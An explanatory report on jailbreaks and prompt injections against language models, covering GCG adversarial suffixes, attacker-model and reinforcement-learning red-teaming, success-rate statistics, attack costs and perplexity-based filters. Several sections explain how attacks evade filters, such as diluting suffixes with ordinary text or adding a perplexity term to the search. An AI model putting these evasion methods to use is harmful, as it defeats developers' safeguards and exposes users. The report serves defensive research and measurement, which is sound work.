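# Human-written and automatically generated attacks on language models: cost, scalability and detectability

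## How attacks are written, generated and measured

A large language model is a program that reads text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and so do agents, which act for a user by reading web pages, sending email or running code. Developers train the models to refuse some requests and to follow instructions from users and from the businesses that build on the models. An attack is an input that makes a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse or act against those instructions. Red-teaming is attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find its faults.

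Hand-written attacks are worded by a person, and automated attacks by a search algorithm or another language model. The two kinds differ in cost, in how many an attacker can produce, and in how easily a filter can tell them from ordinary text. Studies measure both success and cost in different units, so comparing the two kinds requires some vocabulary and a few formulas.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

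A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) reports a harmless case in which an interviewee got a model, by asking for a poem, to give instructions for raising the dead.

A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. For example, a user asks an AI assistant who is coming to an event, and the assistant opens the calendar entry to look. An attacker has written in the entry that the assistant must first email a greeting to an outside address. The injection succeeds if the assistant sends the email. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used this task, among others, to try to break 12 published defences.

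*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) calls this kind of injection indirect because it reaches the model through third-party content such as a web page, a file or a search result. In a direct injection, the user types the attack into the chat and tries to override the developer's instructions. The US standards institute NIST (2025) groups direct injections and jailbreaks as "direct prompting attacks". Everyday usage is even looser, and the programmer Willison (2024) complained that people wrote "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. According to NIST, injections work because a model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so a sentence in a document can act as a command.

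How researchers measure an attack's success depends on what the attack is meant to do. A program can usually check whether an agent sent an email, but deciding whether a chatbot's answer amounts to forbidden help requires judgement, which researchers often leave to another language model.

Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, which may be text alone or may include the probabilities the model gave to each token.

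### How a person works

Inie and colleagues held 28 interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, so the models and many of the tricks are out of date, but the working method is less so. A person types a prompt, reads the reply and rewords the prompt. One interviewee wrote as if to a diligent reader with a high-school education who could not ask questions, then looked for problems in the result and worked backwards from each. Others regenerated the reply to the same prompt, opened a new session so that the earlier conversation would not affect the next answer, or began with a small request and asked for slightly more at every turn. The researchers identified 12 strategies and 35 techniques from the interviews. Many of these were widely shared, since people copied and varied what others had posted.

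Most interviewees who weren't professionals said a single attack took between 15 minutes and an afternoon. They also found that a prompt could work one week and fail the next because developers kept updating the models.

*Don't Listen To Me* (2024) observed 92 people, both novices and experts, trying to write jailbreaks. According to Inie and colleagues' summary of the study, people without computing training also succeeded, and those who rated their own knowledge higher tended to succeed more often.

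### Three ways to automate, and the mixtures

Nasr and colleagues describe human and automated attacks as the same four-step loop: propose candidate inputs, score them, select the promising ones, and update how to propose the next batch. A person does this by reading and thinking. Automated methods fall into three families according to how they generate candidates.

Token search adds arbitrary tokens to the end of a request, replaces them one after another, and keeps the replacements that make a compliant answer more likely. NIST notes that searches commonly use a reply that opens with an affirmative word as a proxy for compliance. The final tokens form an adversarial suffix, which often looks like gibberish. The best-known algorithm, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the model's gradients to choose replacements, so it needs white-box access. Other methods search at random and do not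 need it. A suffix found on a model with public weights sometimes works on a closed one.

The next family of attacks uses a language model to write the prompts. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target answers, a judge model scores the answer, and the attacker model rewrites the prompt based on the score. This requires only black-box access to the target and no human input between rounds. The prompts are readable prose or code because a language model writes them.

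Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model itself. Training rewards each successful attack and adjusts the model's weights so that rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. With only this reward, the model may settle on one attack that works. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes countering this with an extra reward for attacks that differ from earlier ones. Wallace and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train GPT-Red, in self-play against models that were learning to resist it.

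Hybrid attacks combine a person's template or idea with automated search. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes one method, in which people write a seed set of prompts and a generator produces more from it. NIST gives the example of Crescendo, a conversation that starts innocently and works up to the forbidden request. Its inventors first carried it out by hand and then automated it with a language model. In *Don't Listen To Me*, people wrote the prompts, but half the novices and half the experts were allowed to use ChatGPT while drafting. The categories of human-written and automatically generated attacks therefore overlap, as when a script pastes a thousand requests into one hand-written template.

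In 2024 OpenAI observed that automated methods produced more examples of attacks than people did, but tended to repeat known tactics or invent new ones that failed. A year later Nasr and colleagues still noticed no wholly new strategy among the attacks their own search produced, and wrote that expert humans routinely outdid automated attacks. That has since changed at least for prompt injection, where Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red finds more successful attacks than human red-teamers.

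### Loss and perplexity

Filters that look for machine-made gibberish rely on a measure of how predictable a text is. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Run over a finished text of t tokens, x₁ to xₜ, it yields a probability for each token that actually occurs, given the tokens before it. The language-model loss of the text is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

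loss = −(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | earlier tokens)

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

PPL = exp(−(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | earlier tokens))

Loss calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/4, 1/20 and 1/100, their negative logarithms are 1.39, 3.00 and 4.61, which average 3.00 nats. Since exp(3) is about 20, the model's average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

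*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) defines a filter that passes a prompt if its loss is below a limit T. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss is below T exactly when the perplexity is below exp(T). A loss limit of 3 nats therefore passes the same prompts as a perplexity limit of about 20. This conversion does not work for averages over several texts. Two texts with losses of 2 and 4 nats have a mean loss of 3, but their perplexities are 7.4 and 54.6, with a mean of 31 rather than 20.

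Averaging also hides unusual stretches within a text. Suppose 180 ordinary tokens with a loss of 3 nats each come before a 20-token suffix with a loss of 9 nats per token. The whole text has an average loss of 3.6 nats and an unremarkable perplexity of about 37. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes the usual solution, a windowed filter, which averages the loss separately over short stretches and judges the text by the highest average. A window covering just the suffix would have a perplexity above 8,000.

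A perplexity figure means little without the name of the model that computed it. FiQA is a collection of financial documents that researchers use to test retrieval systems. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) scored 100 ordinary FiQA documents with GPT-2, a small, old model, and got an average perplexity of 46.6. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) used the larger Llama-2-7B and got an average of 20.1 on 488 ordinary documents from the same collection. The samples differ, but a model that predicts text better should give lower numbers, and a perplexity limit tuned on one model does not carry over to another. According to the survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), attackers usually compute perplexity with the target model, while defenders tend to use one strong model for everything.

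Text with low perplexity is predictable, but not necessarily natural. The malicious documents in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* had an average perplexity of 154.1 and stood out clearly from ordinary documents. Repeating the malicious text several times made it more predictable and lowered the average to 14.4, below that of the ordinary documents. This report calls an attack fluent if its text has about the same perplexity as ordinary writing.

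Ordinary documents varied widely in the Llama-2-7B measurements, with a mean of 20.1 and a standard deviation of 13.9, so any limit strict enough to be useful will stop some of them. A filter's false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it wrongly flags, and readers can learn very little from a detection rate reported without it.

### Success per attempt and per scenario

An attack success rate (ASR) is a share, so its unit, such as attempts or scenarios, needs to be stated. Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts on each of 20 scenarios, and 40 of the 2,000 attempts work. The rate per attempt is 2%. The rate per scenario is 75% if those successes fall in 15 different scenarios, but 5% if they all fall in one. One of Inie and colleagues' interviewees noticed this confusion early. Some users, the interviewee said, regenerate a reply 100 times, get 12 toxic ones, and claim that the model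 is 12% toxic, although they have tested only one prompt.

A formula links the two units in the simplest case. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then all N of them fail with probability (1−p)^N. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1−p)^N

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39.4% |
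| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.3% |
| 10% | 65.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An attack that fails 99 times in 100 is close to certain to succeed at least once in 500 tries. This favours automated attacks, because programs can retry with little effort. Some attacks consist almost entirely of retrying. Best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, makes small random changes to a prompt until one version works.

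The formula rests on two assumptions that often fail. One is that p is the same for every request. If half of the requests in a set succeed 2% of the time and the other half never do, the average is 1%. The formula then predicts that 99.3% of requests will be broken after 500 tries each, but the true share is 50%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows a milder version of this in real data, from 159 harmful requests put to leading models. For each request, the shortfall from certain success shrank exponentially with the number of tries, as the formula predicts. The average shortfall over all requests usually shrank more slowly, as a power law, because a few requests that were hard to break made up most of what remained. According to *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), the formula holds, with the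 average rate as p, if every attempt uses a freshly drawn request, but fails if all attempts use the same one.

The exact shape of the averaged curve is in dispute. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that it is not a clean power law and offers a theoretical model to explain why. If success rates across requests are log-normally distributed, as the model assumes, the tail of requests with very low success rates thins out faster than any power law.

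The other assumption is that attempts are independent. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a test in which all hundred attempts on each request used the same wording on a target set to answer without randomness, so the attempts were nearly identical. It proposes counting the distinct replies. It also reports queries-to-first-success, the expected position of the first success when the attempts are randomly ordered. With k successes among M attempts, this is (M+1)/(k+1), or about 20 for 4 successes in 100. Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. Wallace and colleagues gave an attacker model the same number of queries either as separate attempts or in a sequence where it could see each reply, and it broke more test cases in sequence.

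### Why success rates from different studies often do not compare

In January 2026, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argued in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published rankings of attacks and models compare figures that measure different things. In their view, two rates can be compared only if the underlying quantities are comparable and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity.

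Their main example of the first condition is a 2023 study that compared GCG with Generation Exploitation, a method that leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks tokens. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the study reported success rates of 31% for GCG and 89% for Generation Exploitation. But GCG got one reply per request, while Generation Exploitation got 8 replies under each of 49 settings, or 392 in all, and succeeded if any one of them worked. Even if each reply had only a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time. A fairer test would have counted GCG as successful if any of 392 suffixes from its search worked.

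The researchers then sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with sampling set to be very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods had reported 88% for the best method on that model and under 60% for most. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable, but a success rate that does not clearly beat plain repetition is little evidence that a sophisticated method adds anything.

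The second condition fails when the requests or the judge are poor. Of ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activity in that earlier comparison, Chouldechova and colleagues found one that would clearly break the policy in question if a model complied, seven borderline and two harmless. As for judges, if α is the true success rate, the expected reported rate is

(true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1−α))

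where the two rates describe the judge. Let α be 50% for two models. A judge that recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures reports 60%. One that recognises 76% and wrongly counts 16% reports 46%. Both are right 80% of the time, and the models look different though they are equally easy to break.

The researchers suggest that gibberish suffixes may push a model into confused answers that a judge mistakes for compliance. This would make automated token search look more successful than it is when compared with human-written attacks. They do not measure the size of this possible effect.

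The argument does not apply to every use of red-teaming. One working attack proves that a weakness exists, whatever the denominator. People and programs can also be compared within a single study if they face the same scenarios, target and test of success. Even then, Nasr and colleagues warn that an average over contestants mixes experts with beginners, and that an attempt by a person takes a very different amount of effort from an attempt by a program.

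### What an attack costs

Five kinds of cost need counting, and few studies report all of them.

- Human time: the hours people spend composing attacks and reading replies.
- Prize money or pay: what a sponsor hands over. A prize is not a wage, since most contestants in an open competition work for nothing.
- Computation: processor time for the attacker model, the judge and, if the attacker runs it, the target.
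- Queries: the number of tries on the target. GCG in its standard form takes 500 steps of 512 queries, or 256,000, for one 20-token suffix. On the attacker's own copy of a model nobody counts them; on a commercial service the provider can cap them or close the account.
- Set-up work: writing and tuning the code, or training an attacker model. People have set-up costs as well, in learning what works.

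Set-up is a one-off cost, so the set-up cost per success falls as the number of successes grows. If set-up costs F, and each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, then S successes cost about F/S + c/p each. Suppose, using invented figures, that a person's attempts cost $5 and work 10% of the time, while a program costs $4,000 to set up and its attempts cost one cent and work 0.1% of the time. Each success then costs $50 for the person and $10 plus a share of the set-up for the program. The person is cheaper up to 100 successes, and the program is cheaper after that. But the program needs about 1,000 queries per success, compared with 10 for the person. If the provider closes an account after 100 attempts, the program has roughly a one-in-ten chance of succeeding at least once with each account, while the person will almost certainly have succeeded.

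## Machine-made suffixes and the first perplexity filters

People wrote nearly all the early jailbreaks by hand, and attempts to find them by automatic search mostly failed. That changed in July 2023, when Zou, Wang and colleagues published the GCG algorithm and its code in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Within six weeks, two other groups proposed filters meant to detect GCG's suffixes by their high perplexity. The models in these experiments are now obsolete, and the success rates are only of historical interest. The filters are still in use, and the first tests already showed their strengths and weaknesses.

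### How GCG chooses its tokens

GCG starts from a suffix of 20 exclamation marks and swaps its tokens one at a time to make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is" and a restatement of the request. Zou and colleagues found that a model that begins this way usually goes on to complete the answer. They included the restatement because a suffix could otherwise make "Sure" likely by changing the subject, for example by asking for a joke.

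The search tries to lower this loss:

L = −log p(target opening | request + suffix)

Trying every possible swap would take too long. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, for example, 20 positions allow about 640,000 single swaps. GCG uses the model's gradients to pick out promising ones, and each step of the search goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of L at every suffix position. This gives a rough estimate, for each token in the vocabulary, of how L would change if that token stood there.
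2. Keep the 256 tokens with the best estimates at each position, which makes 5,120 candidate swaps.
3. Draw 512 of the candidates at random and run the model on each resulting prompt to get the exact value of L.
4. Make the swap that gave the lowest L.

The estimates are rough because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and replacing a whole token is a large one. An older algorithm, AutoPrompt, worked almost the same way as GCG but chose one position before looking for a replacement. Because of this difference, GCG got Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model, to output an exact harmful string in 88% of cases, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt with the same number of model runs.

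L depends only on the probability of the target opening. A suffix in plain English and a jumble of word fragments and brackets have the same L if they make that opening equally likely, so the search does not favor English. Since there are vastly more jumbles than sentences, the search nearly always ends with a jumble. Zou and colleagues noticed a few fragments that made some sense, including a rough instruction for the model to restate its first sentence starting with "Sure". The search kept this instruction because it lowered L.

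Earlier research on attacking language software mostly dealt with text classifiers, such as programs that label film reviews as positive or negative. Attackers had to preserve the text's meaning, because a wrong label on gibberish proves very little, but a jailbreak has no such constraint. Zou and colleagues suggest this as one reason why nobody had built a working attack of this kind sooner, although its components were already known.

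### What the suffixes achieved and what they cost

When GCG searched for a separate suffix for each harmful request, it succeeded on 99 of 100 requests to Vicuna-7B and 56 of 100 to Llama 2 7B Chat. The researchers also searched for a single suffix that would work on all of a set of 25 requests. On 100 new requests, this universal suffix succeeded 98% of the time against Vicuna and 84% against Llama 2.

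To attack commercial chatbots, the researchers optimised suffixes on open models and pasted them into the closed ones. Over 388 requests, at least one of four suffixes worked for 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 46.9% to GPT-4 and 2.1% to Claude 2. Without a suffix, the requests worked 1.8%, 8.0% and 0% of the time. Allowing four attempts per request somewhat overstates the attack's success, and the best single suffix worked for 34.5% of requests to GPT-4. The researchers suspected that the suffixes transferred so well to OpenAI's models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

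A standard search takes 256,000 evaluations for one suffix on one model. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* gives a budget of 513,000 for a suffix optimised on two models, which matches 256,000 evaluations and 500 gradient calculations (one per step) for each model. By its estimate, GCG takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation as comparable attacks on image classifiers. A universal suffix takes even more because the search has to test each candidate on up to 25 requests.

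Nearly all of this computation goes into testing candidates. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) used a version of GCG with 128 candidates per step and varied the assumed compute for the gradient calculation between two and four units. This changed the total compute per step by only about 1% for large models and 5% for models with half a billion parameters. The same study ran attacks that need much less computation. One inserts the request into a randomly chosen template, such as a role-play framing. Another, PAIR, uses an attacker language model to write the prompt, which adds one run of that model per step.

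Zou and colleagues also tried a hybrid attack, in which a hand-edited request was followed by a machine-made suffix. For each request that the suffixes had failed to get past GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording the readable part of the prompt. Nearly all of these requests then worked. If they were the 13% of requests on which all four suffixes had failed, there were about 52 of them and the rewording took at most 26 minutes.

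GCG has since become less effective. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) ran it on newer open models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, and found that success fell as models got larger. The attack succeeded more often with coding requests than with the standard harmful ones. Checking only how the reply begins gave far higher success rates than having GPT-4o assess the reply, as one would expect from an attack that optimises the beginning of the reply.

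### Scoring the suffixes with GPT-2

In August 2023, a month after GCG appeared, Alon and Kamfonas tested whether perplexity could detect its suffixes (*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, 2023). They ran GCG's published code on Vicuna-7B for 67 harmful requests, with 20 suffixes for each, and collected 1,407 machine-made prompts. This took 50 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, or about 45 minutes per request. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the collection would cost $100.

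For comparison, they took 79 hand-written jailbreaks from a public collection whose entries had reportedly worked on GPT-4. They also gathered about 175,000 harmless prompts from seven sources. Two thirds of these were general instructions, and the rest included reasoning problems, questions about Wikipedia passages, requests about Python code, and about 7,000 messages people had sent to GPT-4. They used GPT-2 to compute the perplexity of every prompt.

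Nearly 90% of the machine-made prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. Some still contained the original 20 exclamation marks and scored below 18, because repetition is easy to predict. These prompts did not work as attacks, so Alon and Kamfonas excluded them. All the other machine-made prompts scored above 200. The hand-written jailbreaks had perplexities similar to those of ordinary text.

A simple limit on perplexity still performed poorly, because some harmless prompts scored ten times as high as the attacks. Many of these prompts were single words or short phrases, and others contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. A typo can sharply raise the perplexity of a short text. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), changing "This film is good" to "This film is goodd" raises its GPT-2 perplexity from 137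 to 1,045.

Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on two features, the perplexity of a prompt and its length in tokens. They used LightGBM, a method that combines many small decision trees. To compare it with plain limits they used the F2 score, which penalises a missed attack more heavily than a false alarm:

F2 = 5·TP / (5·TP + 4·FN + FP)

TP is the number of attacks the filter catches, FN is the number it misses, and FP is the number of harmless prompts it flags. A perfect filter scores 100%.

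| Filter | F2, all attacks in the test set | F2 without the hand-written attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Classifier using perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

The best single perplexity limit was 997, so the second row shows about as much as perplexity could do alone. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 genuine machine-made attacks in the test set (98.9%) but none of the 23 hand-written ones.

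The classifier caught 355 attacks and missed 27, so its two F2 scores are possible only if it flagged just one of the about 26,000 harmless prompts in the test set. The limit of 400 also caught nearly all the machine-made attacks, but the same calculation implies that it flagged roughly 250 to 270 harmless prompts, or about 1%.

Length helps because a GCG prompt is never very short. It contains a complete request followed by about 20 tokens of suffix, whereas many of the harmless prompts with extremely high perplexity are only a word or two long. The classifier can therefore accept a high perplexity in a three-word message and flag the same perplexity in a 40-token prompt. Hand-written jailbreaks resemble ordinary prompts in both length and perplexity, and the classifier could not separate them even though about half of the hand-written collection was in its training data.

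There were only 23 hand-written prompts. A filter that caught 12% of such attacks would still miss all 23 about one time in twenty. A useful detection rate on this collection is therefore unlikely, though other people's jailbreaks might look different. GPT-2 computed all the perplexities, and GCG generated all the machine-made prompts at its default settings.

The filter's result on machine-made attacks is also slightly better than it would be in a real deployment. Each request had about 20 suffixes, so prompts containing the same request could land in both the training and the test data. Alon and Kamfonas counted a prompt as an attack if its purpose was harmful, whether or not it worked on any model. The 98.9% detection rate therefore applies to GCG's output in general, including suffixes that would have failed.

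### Diluted suffixes and the windowed filter

The GCG prompts in that test were short, which made them easy to catch, because there was little ordinary text to dilute the suffix. If n ordinary tokens have a loss of 3 nats each, and 20 suffix tokens have a loss of 10 nats each, the perplexity of the whole prompt is

PPL = exp((3n + 200) / (n + 20))

With 20 ordinary tokens, the average loss is 6.5 nats and the perplexity is 665. With 400, the average loss is 3.33 nats and the perplexity is 28, which is normal. In this example, 16 ordinary tokens are enough to bring the prompt's perplexity below a limit of 1,000, and 27 bring it below 400. An attacker can add a page of harmless text at no cost, as long as the suffix still works after it.

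*Baseline Defenses*, by a group mostly at the University of Maryland, tested a windowed filter that used ten tokens per window. In the example above, a window entirely within the suffix has a perplexity of about 22,000, however much text comes before it. The paper set the limits for both the plain and the windowed filter at the highest value found in AdvBench, Zou and colleagues' set of harmful requests, without suffixes.

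Neither filter had trouble with unmodified GCG. The group attacked five open models, and across all of them the only prompts to get through were 1% of those aimed at ChatGLM-6B, which passed the plain filter. The harder test was an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the filter and changes the search to evade it. The group added the suffix's own loss to what GCG tries to lower:

L_total = (1 − α)·L_target + α·L_perplexity

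When α is 0, this is ordinary GCG. As α rises, the search puts more weight on predictable text and less on getting the model to comply. At α = 0.1, almost all the attacks passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. At that value, the attack already worked only about as often as sending the request with no suffix, and raising α further made it useless.

Shorter suffixes did better. At the same α, ten-token suffixes succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 32% for 20-token suffixes and 34% for five-token ones. They also passed the ten-token window filter 32% of the time, compared with 17% for 20 tokens and 27% for five. If passing the filter and succeeding against the model were independent, about one in six ten-token attacks would have done both. The 80% block rate therefore applies to 20-token suffixes, and an attacker who tried several lengths would have done better.

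The two groups drew different lessons from research on images, where people have been attacking and defending classifiers for much longer. Zou and colleagues wrote that detectors had failed universally there because attackers learned to fool the detector and the classifier together. The Maryland group found that this was hard to do with text. An attacker can change an image by tiny amounts in millions of places, but a suffix has only a few positions and each change replaces a whole token. The group also wrote that the weakness of text optimisers "may rapidly change in the future", so their result holds for the optimisers of 2023.

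The filters also flagged harmless prompts. Of the ordinary instructions in AlpacaEval, a set of prompts for testing chatbots, the plain filter flagged 6.3% on average and the windowed one 8.9%. Alon and Kamfonas summarise this as roughly 7%. The rate ranged from 2.5% to 16% depending on the filter and the model that computed the perplexity. This is probably partly because the limit was set at the highest perplexity among AdvBench requests. Those requests are plain English instructions, and the more varied things people type can exceed that limit. The Maryland group called it "untenable" to drop one harmless query in ten, and proposed passing flagged prompts to a further defence instead of refusing them.

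One such defence is to have another language model paraphrase the prompt, which tends to remove the suffix. In tests on Vicuna-7B, this cut GCG's success rate from 79% to 5%, the same as with no suffix. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary prompts by 10% or more, so it makes sense to paraphrase only suspicious prompts.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes how Google tested a windowed filter on emails containing instructions meant to hijack its Gemini assistant. Google set the limit using harmless emails, to keep false alarms rare. The attacks came from beam search, another algorithm that produces unreadable text. The best window, 20 tokens long, detected 81% of the attacks with no false positives, or 90.5% if the filter could wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless emails. The filter did poorly on attacks written in readable language.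 Google also warned that emails containing code, web addresses or mathematics might trigger it, and that a single limit or window length might not suit every subject.

### False alarms among a million prompts

A low false positive rate can still produce far more false alarms than true ones, because most prompts are harmless. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 100 are GCG attacks, and its filter catches 96% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. It will raise 96 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in eleven will be an attack.

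The same calculation for the filters described above gives very different results:

| Filter | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Baseline Defenses*, windowed (8.9% false positives, all attacks caught) | 100 | 89,000 | 0.1% |
| The example above (0.1%) | 96 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Alon and Kamfonas's classifier (1 in 26,000) | 99 | 38 | 72% |

The figure in the last row is very uncertain because it rests on a single false alarm. The true number of false alarms per million could be anywhere from one to about 210, even if the service's users wrote the same kinds of prompts as in the test. A service whose users include many programmers or write in many languages would probably see more false alarms, and Alon and Kamfonas wanted data closer to real use.

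How much false alarms matter depends on what happens to flagged prompts. Refusing 1,000 harmless prompts in a million may be acceptable, especially if users can rephrase and try again. But if a person has to review every alarm, ten wasted reviews for each attack found will soon make the reviewer careless. If half of the 100 attacks were hand-written jailbreaks of the kind Alon and Kamfonas tested, the filter in the example would raise only 48 true alarms, with the same 1,000 false ones.

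### Later tests

Later studies have repeated the comparison with other attacks and scoring models. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) pooled prompts from GCG and three other automated methods, scored them with the much newer Qwen2.5-7B, and removed the 20% with the highest perplexity. Only 213 GCG prompts remained, compared with at least 1,038 from each of the other methods. The high perplexity of GCG's suffixes is therefore not specific to scoring with GPT-2, but automated attacks in general do not share it.

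The detection rate for GCG also varies. *SelfGrader* (2026) tested a perplexity filter in front of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and 62% of the GCG prompts got past it, as did every prompt from the other five sets, including one of hand-written jailbreaks. A looser perplexity limit than in 2023 could explain the poor result on GCG. GCG was also less effective by then. Only 13% of its prompts succeeded without a defence, and 10% with the filter.

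The filter's advantage in that comparison was speed. It took 0.2 seconds, while three methods that use the model's gradients took between 3 and 40 seconds. Two of the slower methods, Gradient Cuff and Token Highlighter, stopped about 86% of the GCG prompts and roughly 90% of the hand-written ones.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) audited six defences with 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, using devices such as role-play and invented personas. Alon and Kamfonas's perplexity filter detected none of them in 3,000 test records. This adds less support to the 0 out of 23 than 3,000 different prompts would, because the records came from only 100. The audit also defined the jailbreaks it was interested in as fluent text with ordinary perplexity, so a filter that looks for unusual perplexity could hardly have caught them. The audit is more useful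 for showing how easily an attacker can find such prompts, since they were already public and nobody had tuned them to evade a filter.

Developers of defences have largely moved on from perplexity filters. According to the survey *SoK* (2025), filters that inspect a prompt before it reaches the model first measured perplexity, then classified whether the prompt's meaning was harmful, and more recently have used a language model to reason about what the user is trying to achieve. The newer methods can in principle recognise a fluent attack, but they need more computation.

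### Perplexity checks in current software

Some software that developers put around language models still includes perplexity checks. The best documented are two in NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails library, which still offered them in October 2026. Both compute perplexity with GPT-2 Large, a bigger version of the model that Alon and Kamfonas used.

NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* describes one check that looks for suffixes like GCG's. It applies to inputs of more than 20 words and measures the beginning and end of the text separately, so a long harmless passage in the middle does not dilute the score. With the default perplexity limit of 1,845.65, the check detected 49 of 50 GCG prompts and wrongly flagged 0.04% of harmless ones. In the example of a million prompts, that rate means about 400 false alarms. NVIDIA set the limit at the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 GCG prompts, which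 guaranteed that the check would detect 49 of them, so the result does not show how well it would detect new ones.

The other check uses perplexity in the opposite direction, to find text that is long and predictable. It divides the input's length by its perplexity and flags the input if the result is too high. Many published jailbreaks fit this pattern because they are elaborate scenarios in fluent English. In NVIDIA's data, half of the jailbreaks scored above 47, while half of the harmless prompts scored below 2.4.

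The two groups differ, but they overlap too much for the check to be of much use alone. At the default limit, it detects 31.19% of jailbreaks and wrongly flags 7.44% of harmless prompts. Among a million prompts containing 100 such jailbreaks, it would flag about 31 of the jailbreaks and about 74,000 harmless prompts. NVIDIA found that many of the false positives resembled the long instructions that developers write for their own systems, and that some were jailbreaks mislabelled as harmless in the data set. NVIDIA considers the check generally safe for simple question answering, where users have little reason to write such long prompts.

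NVIDIA warns that both checks will produce significantly more false positives on code and on languages other than English. If the detector the checks depend on fails to respond, the software logs the failure and lets the prompt through. A developer who does not monitor the detector could therefore lose the protection without noticing.

The main attraction is again how little computing is required. NVIDIA's *Use Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* presents the checks as a fast, lightweight alternative to asking a language model whether each input is safe. When run as a separate server, they take 115 milliseconds on average with a graphics processor, but about two seconds without one.

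LLM Guard, a popular toolkit for screening inputs, includes a gibberish scanner, which *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes as a trained model. ZeroClaw's *Perplexity Filter (Opt-In)* (2026) documents a lighter check for an AI agent, which examines only the end of a message and doesn't run a language model. It measures how predictable the sequence of character types is, counts punctuation and looks for GCG-like mixtures of letters, digits and symbols. ZeroClaw keeps it off by default for compatibility and to keep response times predictable.

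## What fluency costs an automated attacker

A perplexity filter stops the suffixes that the published version of GCG produces, but an attacker who knows about the filter can restrict the search to text that passes it. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) tested five automated attacks with the same requests, target models and perplexity limit, and counted the computation each attack used. The filter lowered the strongest attack's success only from 89% of requests to 82%. That attack starts from a human-written template, and the computation count doesn't include the work of writing it.

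### Scoring text by pairs of tokens

Earlier filters used a language model to compute perplexity. Boreiko and colleagues objected that the scores depend on the model, that nobody can say why a text scored high, that adversarial text can fool a neural network, and that running one costs money. They replaced the language model with a table of how often each token followed another in about a trillion tokens from Dolma, a public collection of web pages, books, scientific papers, forum posts and code.

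A run of N tokens is called an N-gram, and a pair is a bigram. The table estimates the probability of token b after token a as

P(b | a) = C(a, b) / C(a)

where C(a, b) is the number of times the pair occurred and C(a) the number of times a occurred. A pair that never occurred would have a probability of zero and make the perplexity infinite. To avoid this, the researchers add one to the count of every pair, which is known as Laplace smoothing.

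The filter moves a window of eight tokens along the prompt. Eight tokens contain seven pairs, so the perplexity of a window is

PPL = [1/P(w₂|w₁) × 1/P(w₃|w₂) × … × 1/P(w₈|w₇)]^(1/7)

This is the usual formula for perplexity, except that each probability depends on only one earlier token. Suppose an ordinary pair has a probability of 1 in 100 and an unseen pair 1 in a billion. A window's perplexity is then 1,000 with one unseen pair, 10,000 with two, and 100,000 with three. The filter blocks a prompt if any window reaches 38,276, so in this example it would accept two unseen pairs in an eight-token window but not three.

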